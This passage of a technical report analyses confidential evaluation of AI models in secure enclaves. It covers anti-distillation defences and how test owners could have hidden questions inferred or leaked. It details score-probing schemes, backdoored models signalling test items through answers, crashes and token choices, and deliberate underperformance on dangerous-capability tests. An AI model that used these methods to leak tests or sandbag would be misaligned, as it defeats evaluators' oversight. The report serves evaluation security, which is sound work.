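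An outsider could also read the questions beforehand. The 2026 pilot came close to this, because AVERI's prompts came from MLCommons, which gave Google some assurance about their purpose. Of these approaches, this is the only one that a real confidential evaluation has used, though nobody designed it as a check on copying. Outside review suits companies better than states, which would have to trust the reviewer with their secrets.

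Cryptographic proofs could remove the need for a reviewer. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that lets a model's owner prove that a model with secret weights achieved a stated score. The proof can reveal the accuracy without the individual answers, though it also reveals the model's general architecture. An evaluator would instead need to prove that its secret questions followed the agreed rules, but this system assumes that the questions are public.

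Proving that there are no more than 100 questions, and that each is shorter than a set limit, should take fairly little computation. Proving that a detector passed them would take much more, because the proof would have to cover the detector's whole calculation. South and colleagues demonstrated their method on small models, including a language model designed to replicate GPT-2, and needed a separate proof for each token the language model generated. An evaluator and a model owner who both trust the enclave would gain little from such proofs, because attestation already shows that the agreed checks ran. Rivals that don't trust the chip maker would gain more, but they would still need somewhere to run the model on the secret questions.

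## Can answers be altered to spoil copying without spoiling the evaluation?

Query limits and detectors restrict what the evaluator can ask. The model owner could instead alter the answers, so that they stay correct but a model trained on them learns badly. Researchers have developed several ways to do this for companies that sell access to their models. Much of the protection has disappeared in tests where the copier adapted. Altering the answers can also change the score the evaluator wants to measure.

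### Altered probabilities

The idea began with image classifiers, which return a probability for each possible label. A copier trains its own model to reproduce those probabilities, and each example shifts the copy's weights a little. Prediction poisoning, introduced by Orekondy and colleagues in 2020, changes the probabilities so that the shift points as far as possible from the right direction. Gradient redirection, the method in *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022), lets the original model's owner choose the direction of the shift.

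These methods can reduce the protected model's accuracy. At one setting in *Black-Box Dissector* (2021), prediction poisoning lowered a classifier's accuracy from 91.56% to 89.45%. The methods also fail when the copier sees only the top label, according to *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (2022). A language model's text similarly contains the chosen tokens without their probabilities, so the owner has to change the tokens themselves to spoil copying.

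### Antidistillation sampling

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, changed how the model picks each token. The owner doesn't know what model the copier will train, so it uses a small open model, the proxy, as a stand-in. The method works as follows:

1. The owner measures the proxy's loss $\ell$ on a task it wants to protect, such as a large set of maths problems. It computes the gradient $g = \nabla \ell(\theta_P)$, the direction in which changing the proxy's weights $\theta_P$ makes it worse fastest.
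2. It makes a second proxy with its weights moved slightly in that direction, $\theta_P + \epsilon g$.
3. Before the teacher writes each token, both proxies give every candidate token $x$ a log-probability. The scaled difference is
$$\hat\Delta(x) = \frac{\log p(x;\theta_P + \epsilon g) - \log p(x;\theta_P)}{\epsilon}.$$
4. The teacher, with weights $\theta_T$, picks its next token with probability proportional to
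$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\log p(x;\theta_T) + \lambda \hat\Delta(x)\right).$$

Here $\tau$ is the temperature and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the alteration. With $\lambda = 0$, the teacher samples normally. A higher $\lambda$ favours tokens that are more likely under the damaged proxy than under the original.

Training on those tokens tends to do the same kind of damage. A small training step on token $x$ moves the proxy's weights along $\nabla \log p(x)$, which changes its loss in proportion to $\langle \nabla\ell, \nabla\log p(x)\rangle$. This inner product is also the rate at which $\log p(x)$ changes as the weights move along $\nabla\ell$, and step 3 estimates it for every token at once.

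Savani and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as the teacher, an Alibaba model as the proxy and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the student. The teacher could still get 70% of its answers right while training on its text left the student worse than before any copying. Raising the temperature did the same harm to the student only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%.

The alteration is often easy to see. In one example, from a setting where the teacher scored about 71%, the teacher's reasoning repeated the word "fiber" and claimed that its main role was to provide XML-RPC requests, a way for programs to call each other. It then solved the problem correctly. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) calls this pattern "anti-distillation hacking". The method in *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) is meant to avoid it by altering only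 a few sentences that the rest of the reasoning depends on.

### Copiers that adapt

The student in those tests gave every answer equal weight in training. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, repeated the test with an adaptive student that gave more weight to the answers it could learn most from. They also tried Product-of-Experts, a defence that needs less computation. It mixes the teacher's probabilities with the proxy's, so that a token's probability is proportional to $p_T(x)^{1-\gamma}\,p_P(x)^{\gamma}$. This makes the teacher less likely to write tokens to which the proxy gives low probability, which are probably the ones a student has yet to learn.

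Both defences used the same DeepSeek teacher and Llama student as before. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost on GSM8K (school maths) and MATH (competition maths).

| Defence | Test | Teacher's loss | Ordinary student's loss | Adaptive student's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antidistillation sampling | GSM8K | 5 | 23 | 5 |
| Product-of-Experts | GSM8K | 6 | 18 | 7 |
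| Antidistillation sampling | MATH | 0.6 | 6 | 2 |
| Product-of-Experts | MATH | 1.7 | 6 | 2 |

Antidistillation sampling lowered the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K about as much as it lowered the adaptive student's, and it made the teacher take nearly three times as long to write its answers. Allouah and colleagues call the adaptive student's results a lower bound on leakage, because a real copier could do more than reweight the answers.

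Javaheri and colleagues argue that copiers would follow distillation with reinforcement learning, so they tested antidistillation sampling under those conditions. At a strength that reduced the teacher's accuracy by 30%, a small Alibaba student averaged 30.7% on three maths tests, compared with 38.0% for one trained on unaltered answers. After reinforcement learning, the two scored 41.3% and 40.6%, so the defence no longer had any benefit. It remained effective against a Llama student, which scored 21.4% after the same training, compared with 27.9% with unaltered answers and 24.3% with no copying. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that this student may simply have had a worse teacher.

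All the models in these tests were small, and the tests covered only mathematics. Other papers test defences less severely. *DistillGuard* (2026) considers only naive copiers, so it treats its results as upper bounds on protection. According to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, researchers have not agreed on what kind of attacker a defence should withstand, which matters if someone relies on the defence to justify regulatory compliance. Rival states would have the same problem if an agreement between them required "altered answers" without specifying how much data and computing power the copier might have.

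### Rewriting or withholding the reasoning

An owner can also let the model answer normally and have a second model rewrite the reasoning. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, with the same DeepSeek teacher and OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b as the rewriter. They used a language model to search for the rewriting instructions that lowered students' accuracy most. On GSM8K, the Llama student's accuracy fell from 57.7% to 8.6%, while the teacher's rose from 88.8% to 91.6%. On MATH, the teacher's accuracy rose by about 22%. The rewriter had corrected some of the teacher's mistakes.

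Two adaptations, paraphrasing the text and giving more weight to its informative steps, left the student even worse off. Ma and colleagues tested only ordinary distillation, so they don't show whether the effect would survive reinforcement learning.

Allouah and colleagues found that in the rewritten GSM8K data published by Ma and colleagues, the median length of the reasoning had dropped from 240 words to 2, and 72% of the rewritten versions had five words or fewer. Much of the protection may therefore have come from deleting the reasoning, which an owner can do without a rewriter. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) presents a method that is meant to keep the information, and the checks that it does so included human judges. Ma and colleagues describe the method's effect on copying as limited.

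Commercial services usually show a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. Javaheri and colleagues found that these summaries, together with the final answers, were about as useful to a copier as the hidden reasoning. They had a weak model expand the summaries and answers of Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6 into full reasoning, then trained a student model on the result. They could make the comparison with hidden reasoning only for Claude and GPT. The expansion only had to show the student useful steps, so it didn't have to match the original reasoning.

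Withholding all the reasoning leaves less to copy, but the evaluator can then read only the final answers. A long final answer, such as a proof, may still contain most of the steps.

### Watermarks that carry over

A watermark can help the owner prove copying later, but doesn't prevent it. In a common type, a secret key determines which tokens are favoured at each point in the text, and the model picks them slightly more often than usual. A student model trained on enough of this text develops the same preference, an effect that *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) named radioactivity. With access to the student's weights, the paper's tests detected the watermark when 10% of the training data carried it. The probability of such a result by chance alone was below $10^{-10}$.

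*TextSeal* (2026) applies the idea to reasoning. The researchers trained an Alibaba model with 3 billion weights on a larger model's watermarked answers to 5,000 maths problems. They then fed it those answers token by token and counted how often its top prediction was a token the watermark favoured. All three watermarks they tried showed up clearly in its predictions.

Ma and colleagues planted a secret association between two phrases in 10% of the answers, so that a model trained on them would complete the first phrase with the second. Using 20 queries per trial, they detected this watermark in at least 99% of trials for each of three student models, with false alarms in at most 2%. They could still detect it when the copier filtered or paraphrased the text.

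Because the owner never sees the questions or the transcripts, the planted phrase suits a confidential evaluation better than a test that needs the original answers, such as *TextSeal*'s. But it works only if the owner can query the suspected copy. A company can test a competitor's public model, but a state is unlikely to be able to query a model that a rival's military trained in secret. Watermarks can also make the answers less accurate. When Ma and colleagues tried a well-known token watermark, the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 88.8% to 71.2%.

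### What alteration does to the evaluation

Suppose an agreement treats a score of 60% or more on the earlier 100-item test as dangerous, and the model's true success rate on those items is 61%. The owner uses a defence that lowers the average score by two points, to 59%. With 20 answers per item, the standard error is about 0.8 points, so the model would score below the threshold about 10% of the time with unaltered answers and about 90% of the time with altered ones. Running the test more often makes this worse, because it reduces the chance variation but not the two-point shift.

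If the evaluator knew that the defence lowered the score on its own test by two points, it could add them back. But the drop depends on the test and the settings, as the table of defences shows. When Allouah and colleagues replaced the proxy with a smaller one and kept the strength at 0.052, the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K fell to 21%. An owner who wanted a low score on a dangerous-capability test could choose such a setting and call it protection against copying.

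Rewriting can also raise the score. If the rewriting model corrects the tested model's chemistry mistakes, the score measures the two models together, and a harmless model might fail the test.

A defence that leaves the average unchanged can still spoil the scores on individual items. A two-point loss on 100 items could mean that two correct answers became wrong, or that six became wrong and four wrong ones became right. The ten changed answers in the second case would matter to an evaluator comparing versions item by item. A changed answer would matter even more on an item about nerve agents, where one success in 300 tries could be the most important result of the test.

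Alteration also damages the reasoning, which evaluators may need to read to tell whether a model is underperforming on purpose. In the XML-RPC example, the defence made a capable model appear to refuse a question before answering it. An evaluator who didn't know about the defence might take this for deception. Product-of-Experts produces more readable reasoning, but Allouah and colleagues found that it removes most of the hesitation and backtracking, and sometimes reaches the answer by a different method. The evaluator would be studying reasoning that the unaltered model might never have produced.

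Altering answers, like limiting their number, doesn't make a single dangerous answer safe to release, because the alterations are meant to keep the final answer correct.

### Clean grading with altered release

The enclave can keep the alteration away from the score:

1. The model answers every question normally, and the clean answers stay in the enclave's encrypted memory.
2. The evaluator's grading code marks the clean answers, and the enclave releases the score in the agreed format.
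3. A separate routine produces altered text from the same run, and the enclave releases it for the evaluator to read.
4. The enclave deletes the clean answers and shuts down.

In the worked case, the model would score 61% on average, no matter how strong the alteration was. Such an arrangement doesn't appear in the published accounts of the 2024 and 2026 pilots, and the studies above tested their defences on models that answer customers directly.

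Antidistillation sampling can't alter an existing answer, so using it in step 3 would require the model to answer again, and the evaluator would read text that the grader never marked. A rewriter starts from the marked answer, but it might correct a mistake, and the evaluator would then see a good solution with a mark of zero.

The evaluator has to trust the automatic grader, because it can't check the grades against the unaltered answers. In the 2026 pilot, AVERI's staff graded the answers themselves, which this arrangement would rule out. The evaluator could first test the grader on models whose answers it can read in full. This would find ordinary mistakes, but not a weakness that only the owner's model exploits.

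The evaluator also has to trust the routine that alters the text. If the routine is a neural network, reading its code wouldn't show whether it removes signs of deliberate underperformance along with the material useful to copiers, as with a detector. The evaluator could ask the enclave to grade both the original and the altered text and release both scores. A large gap would show that the routine had changed the substance of the answers, but matching scores wouldn't rule out changes that a human reader might notice.

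Random sampling, as with a sealed log, would be a better check. After the run, the enclave would choose 10 of the 100 items and release their clean answers. If the routine had hidden something important in 10 of the 100 answers, the sample would have a 67% chance of including at least one. Over 20 versions of the model, the evaluator would receive 200 clean answers, about a quarter of the number of training examples in LIMO. The owner would have to accept that the sample might contain a dangerous answer, because a right to remove answers would let it hide anything.

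Once the evaluator has that clean sample, the other 1,800 altered answers add little that it can rely on. A rival state would also have the computing power to undo some of the alteration and train on those answers. Releasing only the score and the clean sample would probably suit both sides better.

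## How can a model owner work out the test from its scores?

Query limits and altered answers protect the model. The test needs protection too, because the model's owner can learn about it even if the enclave releases only a score. The best evidence comes from public machine-learning contests. On Kaggle, a platform that hosts them, entrants usually see the test examples without the correct answers, called labels. They submit guesses, receive a score and try again, and they can work out the labels by choosing their guesses carefully.

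### Working out the answers to visible questions

Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, did this with a score called log-loss. Entrants submit a probability for every possible label, and the score is

$$\ell = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $p_i$ is the probability the entrant gave to the correct label of example $i$. An entrant who is certain and right every time has a loss of zero.

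Whitehill illustrates the attack with a test of two examples and three possible labels, here A, B and C. For the first example, the entrant gives A a probability of $e^{-2}$, B a probability of $e^{-1}$ and C the rest. For the second, A gets $e^{-8}$, B gets $e^{-4}$ and C gets the rest. The table shows the loss for each combination of correct labels.

| | Second label is A | Second label is B | Second label is C |
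|---|---|---|---|
| First label is A | 5.00 | 3.00 | 1.01 |
| First label is B | 4.50 | 2.50 | 0.51 |
| First label is C | 4.35 | 2.35 | 0.36 |

All nine losses are different, so a loss of 3 means the first label is A and the second is B. The entrant doesn't need to know anything about the examples.

For a larger test, the entrant works through the examples in batches:

1. For examples whose labels it already knows, the entrant gives the correct label a probability of almost 1. They add almost nothing to the loss.
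2. For the next six examples, it uses probabilities chosen in advance so that every combination of labels gives a different loss.
3. For all the others, it gives each of the three labels a probability of 1/3. Each of these adds exactly $\log 3$ to the total, whatever its label.
4. It subtracts the known parts from the reported loss and tries all 729 combinations of six labels to find the one that fits.

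Whitehill tried this on a 2017 Kaggle contest to sort medical images of the cervix into three categories. After 98 rounds, the attack had recovered all 512 labels and reached a loss of 0.00000. Whitehill ranked 4th of 848 without training a classifier or even downloading the images. Kaggle allowed five submissions a day, so 98 rounds fit into 20 days. The final ranking used a larger test set that included the same 512 images. For the other 75% of the set, Whitehill's entry gave each category a probability of 1/3, and it fell to 225th.

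The 512 labels contain $512 \times \log_2 3 \approx 812$ bits, so each submission yielded about 8 bits, more than a whole-number score from 0 to 100 can carry. Whitehill couldn't extend the batches to seven examples because some of the 2,187 possible label combinations gave losses too close together to tell apart.

Many contests score only part of the test set and don't tell entrants which part. Whitehill simulated this with 2,048 examples, only a fixed 512 of which counted toward the score. An entrant can check whether an example counts by changing only that example's guess and seeing whether the score moves. When the simulated site reported the loss to five decimal places, 93.6% of the inferred labels were right. With one decimal place, 38.8% were right, slightly more than the 33.3% expected from guessing.

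A model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, can also reveal test labels. *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests* (Whitehill, 2015) gives the example of an entrant who scores 0.985 on 100 examples and knows that 45 are negative and 55 positive. The entrant can be certain that the 7 lowest-ranked examples are negative and the 17 highest-ranked are positive. But Whitehill also proved that the number of labelings consistent with a given AUC grows exponentially with the size of the test, so one such score can't reveal every label in a large test.

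A model owner can learn about a test's answers even if the only score reported is the number correct. Suppose the owner submits 20 sets of random answers to 100 yes-or-no questions, flips every answer in the sets that scored below 50, and then takes a majority vote on each question. The resulting set of answers has an expected score of about 64. Whitehill credits an attack of this kind to Blum and Hardt, whose *The Ladder* (2015) also proposes a way of publishing scores that resists it.

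### Counting the topics in a hidden test

In a confidential evaluation, the owner never sees the questions, so it can't match a guess to a particular question. Some Kaggle contests now work similarly. *The Kaggle Book* (Massaron and Banachewicz, 2022) describes "code competitions", in which entrants submit a program and Kaggle runs it on test data they haven't seen, apart from a few examples. The entrant's program still reads every question, as does a model in an enclave, and the owner decides how the model reacts to what it reads.

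For example, the owner can use random answers without seeing the questions. A program can compute a random-looking yes or no from the wording of each question, and a later version can take the majority vote. The owner's score would rise to about 64 without the owner learning any of the questions.

A state that wants to know what the test is about could build a version of its model that answers questions about power grids normally and gives wrong answers to everything else. The score is then the number of power-grid items that the model can solve. If the secret suite has 100 items on five topics and the model can solve all of them, the score is the number of those items that concern power grids.

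| Version | Questions it tries to answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Power grids | 40 |
| 2 | Nerve agents | 25 |
| 3 | Pathogens | 15 |
| 4 | Nuclear weapons | 12 |

If the owner knows what the five topics are, the remaining 8 items must belong to the last topic. Identifying this topic mix takes 22 bits, and three whole-number scores carry at most 20 bits, so no method is guaranteed to find it in fewer than four runs.

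The owner can count the multiple-choice questions on a topic even if its model can't solve them. If each question has four options, the owner would submit a version of the model that picks A on every power-grid question and gives no valid answer to anything else, then three more versions that do the same with B, C and D. Each question has one right option, so the four scores add up to the number of power-grid questions. Four topics would take 16 runs, which is within the 20 in the earlier example.

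A more detailed score would speed this up. Suppose the enclave released a log-loss to four decimal places and the model knew the answers. A version could give the right option a probability of $e^{-1}$ on power-grid questions, $e^{-0.01}$ on nerve-agent questions and nearly 1 on the rest. The loss would be $(40 \times 1 + 25 \times 0.01)/100 = 0.4025$, so the owner could work out both counts from one run. A pass/fail verdict would make this much slower. If the pass mark is 60 and a version fails only the power-grid questions, the owner learns only whether the test has more than 40 of them.

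Once the owner knows the topic mix, it can use its remaining runs to look for finer details, such as how many of the 25 nerve-agent items concern production. It could also submit a version of the model that fails only when a question names a particular compound. If the score doesn't drop, the test probably has no such question. In *Kaggle hacking* (Towards Data Science, 2022), a contestant describes using a submission to run a simple hypothesis test on a protected dataset. Nobody seems to have published an attempt to do this to a real dangerous-capability test.

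Decoy items don't prevent this kind of counting if the enclave discards them before it calculates the score. They can still mislead someone who steals the questions, but they don't affect the score, so an owner who counts topics through scores counts only the real items.

### How many scores it would take to rebuild a test

Dinur and Nissim (2003) studied the general problem in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*. Their database is a string of $n$ bits, and each query returns the sum of a chosen subset of the bits. Recovering the string one bit at a time takes $n$ queries, but querying overlapping subsets can take fewer. Three sums are enough to determine any four bits: the sum of bits 1, 2 and 4, the sum of bits 1, 3 and 4, and the sum of bits 2, 3 and 4. If these sums are 2, 3 and 2, the string must be 1011.

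Dinur and Nissim proved that small errors in the answers don't prevent this. If the errors are much smaller than $\sqrt{n}$, an efficient algorithm can recover almost the whole string with a number of queries polynomial in $n$. Dwork and Nissim write in *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases* that a database that answers a number of queries proportional to its size therefore needs so much noise that it becomes almost useless.

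Each bit of the string could stand for a question that the model owner suspects is in the test, with a 1 if it is. If a version of the model solves only a chosen subset of these questions, its score is the number of questions in that subset that are in the test. Suppose the evaluator had carelessly picked its 100 items from the 3,668 public questions in WMDP. There are about $2^{657}$ ways to do this, so at 6.7 bits per score, the owner would need at least 99 runs to be sure of identifying all 100 items. With only 20 runs, it would do better to check the questions that worried it most.

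A model owner would need many scores to learn the wording of a question that isn't on its list. Each question contains about 1,600 bits, so learning one would take around 240 whole-number scores, and learning the whole test would take about 24,000. A state with its own weapons specialists would need fewer runs than these figures suggest, because it could better guess what experts would ask.

Some contestants have used prior knowledge in this way. In a Kaggle contest on predicting laboratory earthquakes, one team probed the scores to reach first place on a public leaderboard of 4,500 teams. According to the team's account, *How to LB probe on Kaggle* in Towards Data Science, the team first worked out facts about the test data. It then used mixed integer programming, a method for finding whole-number solutions that satisfy constraints, to search the remaining possibilities as its score gradually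 improved.

### What repeated scoring has done to public tests

Developers can also learn about a test without meaning to, by keeping the changes that raise their scores. This has worried the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest based on the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles, in which entrants' programs run on hidden puzzles without internet access, much as a model would in an enclave. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) estimated that organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. Each score might reveal a tiny amount about the tasks. The estimate may be low, because the 2024 contest alone received 17,789 entries, though some may never have produced a score.

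It is unclear how much the entrants learned. The winners of the 2024 contest scored 53.5% on the reused tasks. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same team scored 56.0% on another 100 tasks, introduced only in mid-2024. If the team had tuned its program heavily to the reused tasks, it should have done worse on the newer ones. But a score on 100 tasks has a standard error of about 5 points, and the two sets may differ in difficulty, so some tuning could have gone unnoticed. The organisers now use 120 tasks for scores during the contest and another 120 for the final result (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026).

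On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, users compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there before it released Llama 4, and that a few companies could publish only their best results.

Choosing the best of many scores raises the published score even if the company learns nothing about the test. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. On the 100-item test, chance variation between runs has a standard error of about 3.5 points if the model gets half its answers right. The best of 27 identical versions would score about 7 points above the average. An owner who wanted its model to look harmless could report the lowest score, about 7 points below the average.

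Chatbot Arena also gave companies some of the prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70% raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Their paper discloses that several of them work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

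Trask and colleagues cite Meta's 27 variants as a reason to doubt public benchmarks. An enclave would have hidden the prompts from Meta, but it wouldn't by itself have stopped the company from submitting them all and publishing the best score.

The broadest evidence on repeated scoring is more reassuring. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) covers more than 100 Kaggle contests. Entrants see their scores on one part of the test set throughout a contest, and Kaggle uses a separate part once to decide the final ranking. If entrants had tuned their models to the first part, their scores should have fallen on the second. To their surprise, Roelofs and colleagues found "little evidence of substantial overfitting". *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also reports that the two sets of scores generally move in parallel over time, but that entrants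 can easily overfit the first part.

Individual entrants have overfitted to public leaderboards. *Towards impactful challenges* (2023) describes one who set up an automatic job to resubmit slightly altered entries five times a day, the most the platform allowed. The entrant finished first on the public leaderboard and seventh on the private one.

*A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives a more recent example from a Kaggle contest that included cryptarithms, puzzles in which symbols stand for digits. Competitors discussed which rule to use as the default for these puzzles, and one choice raised the public score but lowered the private one, probably because the public and private test sets had different mixes of puzzles. If so, the competitors, who only wanted to win, were measuring a hidden test's mix of puzzles through its scores, much as the four versions in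 the table would.

### Why a hostile state could learn more

Roelofs and colleagues measured whether scores fell on fresh data. A state probing a test to gather intelligence might never try to raise its score, so this comparison would show nothing unusual even if the state had learned the test's entire mix of topics.

Ordinary developers' models are also poor probes of the test. Developers change their models to improve them, so successive versions probably answer most questions alike and get similar scores. If a score rises from 61 to 63, the developer can't tell whether the change helped or the rise was chance. A state trying to work out the test would build versions whose scores differ widely depending on the test's contents.

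A state could also get round a limit on runs by submitting models through several companies and combining the results. Something similar happened in a medical imaging contest that counted only each team's latest submission. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026) quotes the organisers, who later found several accounts that seemed to belong to one group because they had identical scores across many test cases. A state could avoid identical scores by varying its models slightly.

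Probing leaves traces if the evaluator also receives the scores. Supposed versions of one model that score 40, 25, 15 and 12 would look odd. The state could make the probe less obvious by taking a model that scores 70 and making it fail every power-grid question while answering the rest as usual. Suppose the model normally solves 70% of the questions on every topic, and its score drops by 28 points, to 42. With a standard error of 3.5 points on each score, the state could estimate that the test had 40 power-grid items, give or take 7. A 28-point drop might still attract attention. If the model deliberately failed only a quarter of those questions, the drop would be just 7 points, but the state would need about 16 times as many runs to get an equally precise estimate.

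The evaluator's code could check inside the enclave for model versions that suddenly fail a whole topic. But a company that had removed dangerous chemistry from its model as a safety measure would produce the same pattern, so the evaluator could not tell from the scores whether the owner was probing the test.

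## Could the tested model itself carry test items out of the enclave?

A state that probes a test through its scores has to decide beforehand what to look for, but the model it submits receives every question in full. If the state has built that model to pass on its inputs, the evaluator's secret questions could leak out of the enclave.

A leak through the tested model is the hardest to prevent. The enclave can keep the cloud company and the owner's staff away from the questions, but the model has to read them, and its owner could have trained it to do almost anything. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (2017) showed that a model can store secret data and later reveal it through its weights or its answers. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) showed that, for some training methods, planted behaviour can be undetectable in principle, even to someone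 who has all the weights and the training data. Nobody has a method that could certify a large language model free of hidden behaviour, so inspecting the weights wouldn't rule out a leak even if the owner allowed it.

The evaluator therefore has to assume that the model is hostile and work out how much it could send. Security researchers treat untrusted programs in the same way. *Prevention of Microarchitectural Covert Channels on an Open-Source 64-bit RISC-V Core* (2020) describes Lampson's confinement problem using a Trojan, a program that holds a secret and tries to leak it, and a spy outside who tries to read the signal. A deliberate leak is the worst case, so a limit that holds against a model crafted to leak also holds against one that repeats a question by accident.

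### What the model controls in each release

A hostile model can't change the format of the release, but it decides much of the content because it writes the answers. It can refuse a question it could have answered, get an item wrong on purpose, or produce output that crashes the software around it. Whatever it does, the number of possible releases limits how much information it can send. The table applies this limit to the earlier 100-item test, which takes 160,000 bits to write out.

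| Release | What the model can vary | Bits per run | Bits over 20 runs | Share of the test's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Whether it passes | 1 | 20 | 0.01% |
| Whole-number score | How many items it gets right | 6.7 | 133 | 0.08% |
| Score and number of refusals | How many it gets right, gets wrong and refuses | 12.3 | 247 | 0.15% |
| Scores on the five topics | How many it gets right in each | 20.9 | 419 | 0.26% |
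| Item-by-item marks | Right or wrong on each item | 100 | 2,000 | 1.25% |
| Marks that show refusals | Right, wrong or refused on each item | 158 | 3,170 | 2% |
| Full transcripts | Every word | 1.6 million | 32 million | 200 copies |

An evaluator needs to know how often the model refused, but reporting that number with the score nearly doubles the information the output can carry. Text can carry far more. A 1,000-token answer has room for ten test items, so quoting even one answer in the evaluator's public report could be a serious leak.

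How much the model could carry out depends largely on whether it can remember one question while it answers another. If it can, the item-by-item marks from 20 runs could together spell out a little more than one item. If a fresh copy of the model answers each question, each mark can depend only on its own question, and 20 runs give at most 20 bits about each item. That is enough to pick out one question from a list of about a million, but far less than the 1,600 bits needed to write out a question the owner has never seen. With fresh copies, a quoted answer could also reveal only the question it answers.

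Signalling through wrong answers would normally hurt the owner's score, but on a dangerous-capability test the owner wants a low score. If any score of 60 or more counts as dangerous, a model can get any whole-number score from 0 to 59 and still pass. Its score can therefore carry 5.9 bits per run, almost as much as if every score were allowed. A pass/fail verdict leaks much less, because a model that has to pass every time can't signal anything. If the owner can tolerate up to two failures in 20 runs, there are 211 possible sequences of verdicts, which carry at most 7.7 bits instead of 20. This advantage disappears if the owner can submit trial versions whose failures have no consequences.

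For the leak to succeed, the model's owner also has to see the released output. In the 2026 pilots, where OpenMined says Google DeepMind couldn't see the responses, a hostile model's answers would have gone only to the evaluator. Rival states would find it harder to keep outputs from the model's owner. A state whose model has failed will want to see the evidence, and under an agreement that restricts deployment, someone has to tell it the verdict.

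### Containing the model

The ceilings in the table apply only if the release is the model's sole way out. Six measures help to make that true.

The enclave can run the model with no network connection, so that neither the owner's code nor a model that can use a browser or command line can send questions to an outside address. A short public routine passes each question to the model server, the program that loads the weights and produces answers, and collects the reply. The owner needs a connection to upload the weights, so the enclave should close it before decrypting the test. For agent tasks that require web pages, the evaluator can load copies in advance. Outsiders can still observe running time and answer length. They may also pick up signals through shared hardware, which *Your Processor Leaks Information* (2016) treats as a separate problem from running time.

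The enclave should also clear everything between questions and between runs, including files, conversation history and stored calculations. The only exceptions are the weights, which can stay loaded if no software can alter them, and the counters for the output budget and the query limit, which have to be kept where the model can't change them. This prevents the model from pooling questions or carrying one evaluator's questions into another's test. It doesn't prevent a slow leak over many runs, because the evaluator supplies the same test each time. Baker and colleagues count the ability to wipe an AI system's memory as an advantage of AI auditors over human ones, who can't forget what they read on request.

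When the run ends, the enclave destroys its copy of the weights, and the owner still has the original. Destroying the copy matters most if the evaluation includes fine-tuning, which can leave traces of the test in the weights. The weights of Llama 2 7B have room for about 700,000 copies of the 100-item test, and an owner who got the fine-tuned version back could search it for test items with no time limit. Destroying the weights doesn't undo leaks through the release.

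It also prevents the evaluator from checking later that the owner deployed the model it submitted. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests having the enclave sign a fingerprint of the weights and code, which inspectors could compare with the deployed model's fingerprint. The enclave should compute the fingerprint before loading the test, so that nothing the model reads can affect it. The comparison would also discourage owners from submitting a model crafted to smuggle out test items, because they would have to deploy that model too.

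Grading also needs protection from the tested model. If another AI model grades the answers, an answer could contain text that steers the grader, and the grader's comments could repeat the question. The grader should run separately and output only one of a few fixed marks. For multiple-choice questions, a few lines of public code can compare the letters instead. Either method keeps the tested model's words out of the release. The tested model can still choose which items to get wrong, and it may still trick an AI grader into giving a false mark, but neither tactic can release more bits than the table allows.

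Errors can reveal far more than results. Software that crashes often reports what it was working on, and engineers may receive a crash dump, a copy of the program's memory. A one-megabyte dump could hold 50 copies of the test. When NCC Group (2025), a security firm, reviewed a Google system, it checked whether a crash could expose private data and which outgoing connections the system allowed. An enclave can replace every error message with one fixed message. A hostile model can still crash on purpose, but for a whole-number score from 0 to 100, this only raises the number of possible results from 101 to 102. Counting a crash as a wrong answer avoids the extra result, but an ordinary bug would then look like a lack of ability.

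The same rule should apply if the enclave stops itself. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model tried to alter its weights or the software around it, the enclave's fingerprint would no longer match and the enclave would halt at once. That might stop tampering, but the model could also use the halt as a signal. The fingerprint wouldn't change if the model signalled only through its answers.

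Finally, the evaluator can supply the random numbers that the model server uses to pick tokens. If the owner's software supplies them, it can hide a message in token choices that look random. If the evaluator supplies them, the software can't hide a message this way, and the enclave can repeat some questions with the same numbers to check that the answers match. Small variations in the calculation can also make repeated answers differ, and Baker and colleagues outline ways to control them. An owner who suspects the evaluator of choosing numbers that provoke unusual answers can insist that each side submit a number and that the enclave combine them. Whoever supplies the numbers, the weights still influence every word, so the owner can still craft a model that sends information through its answers.

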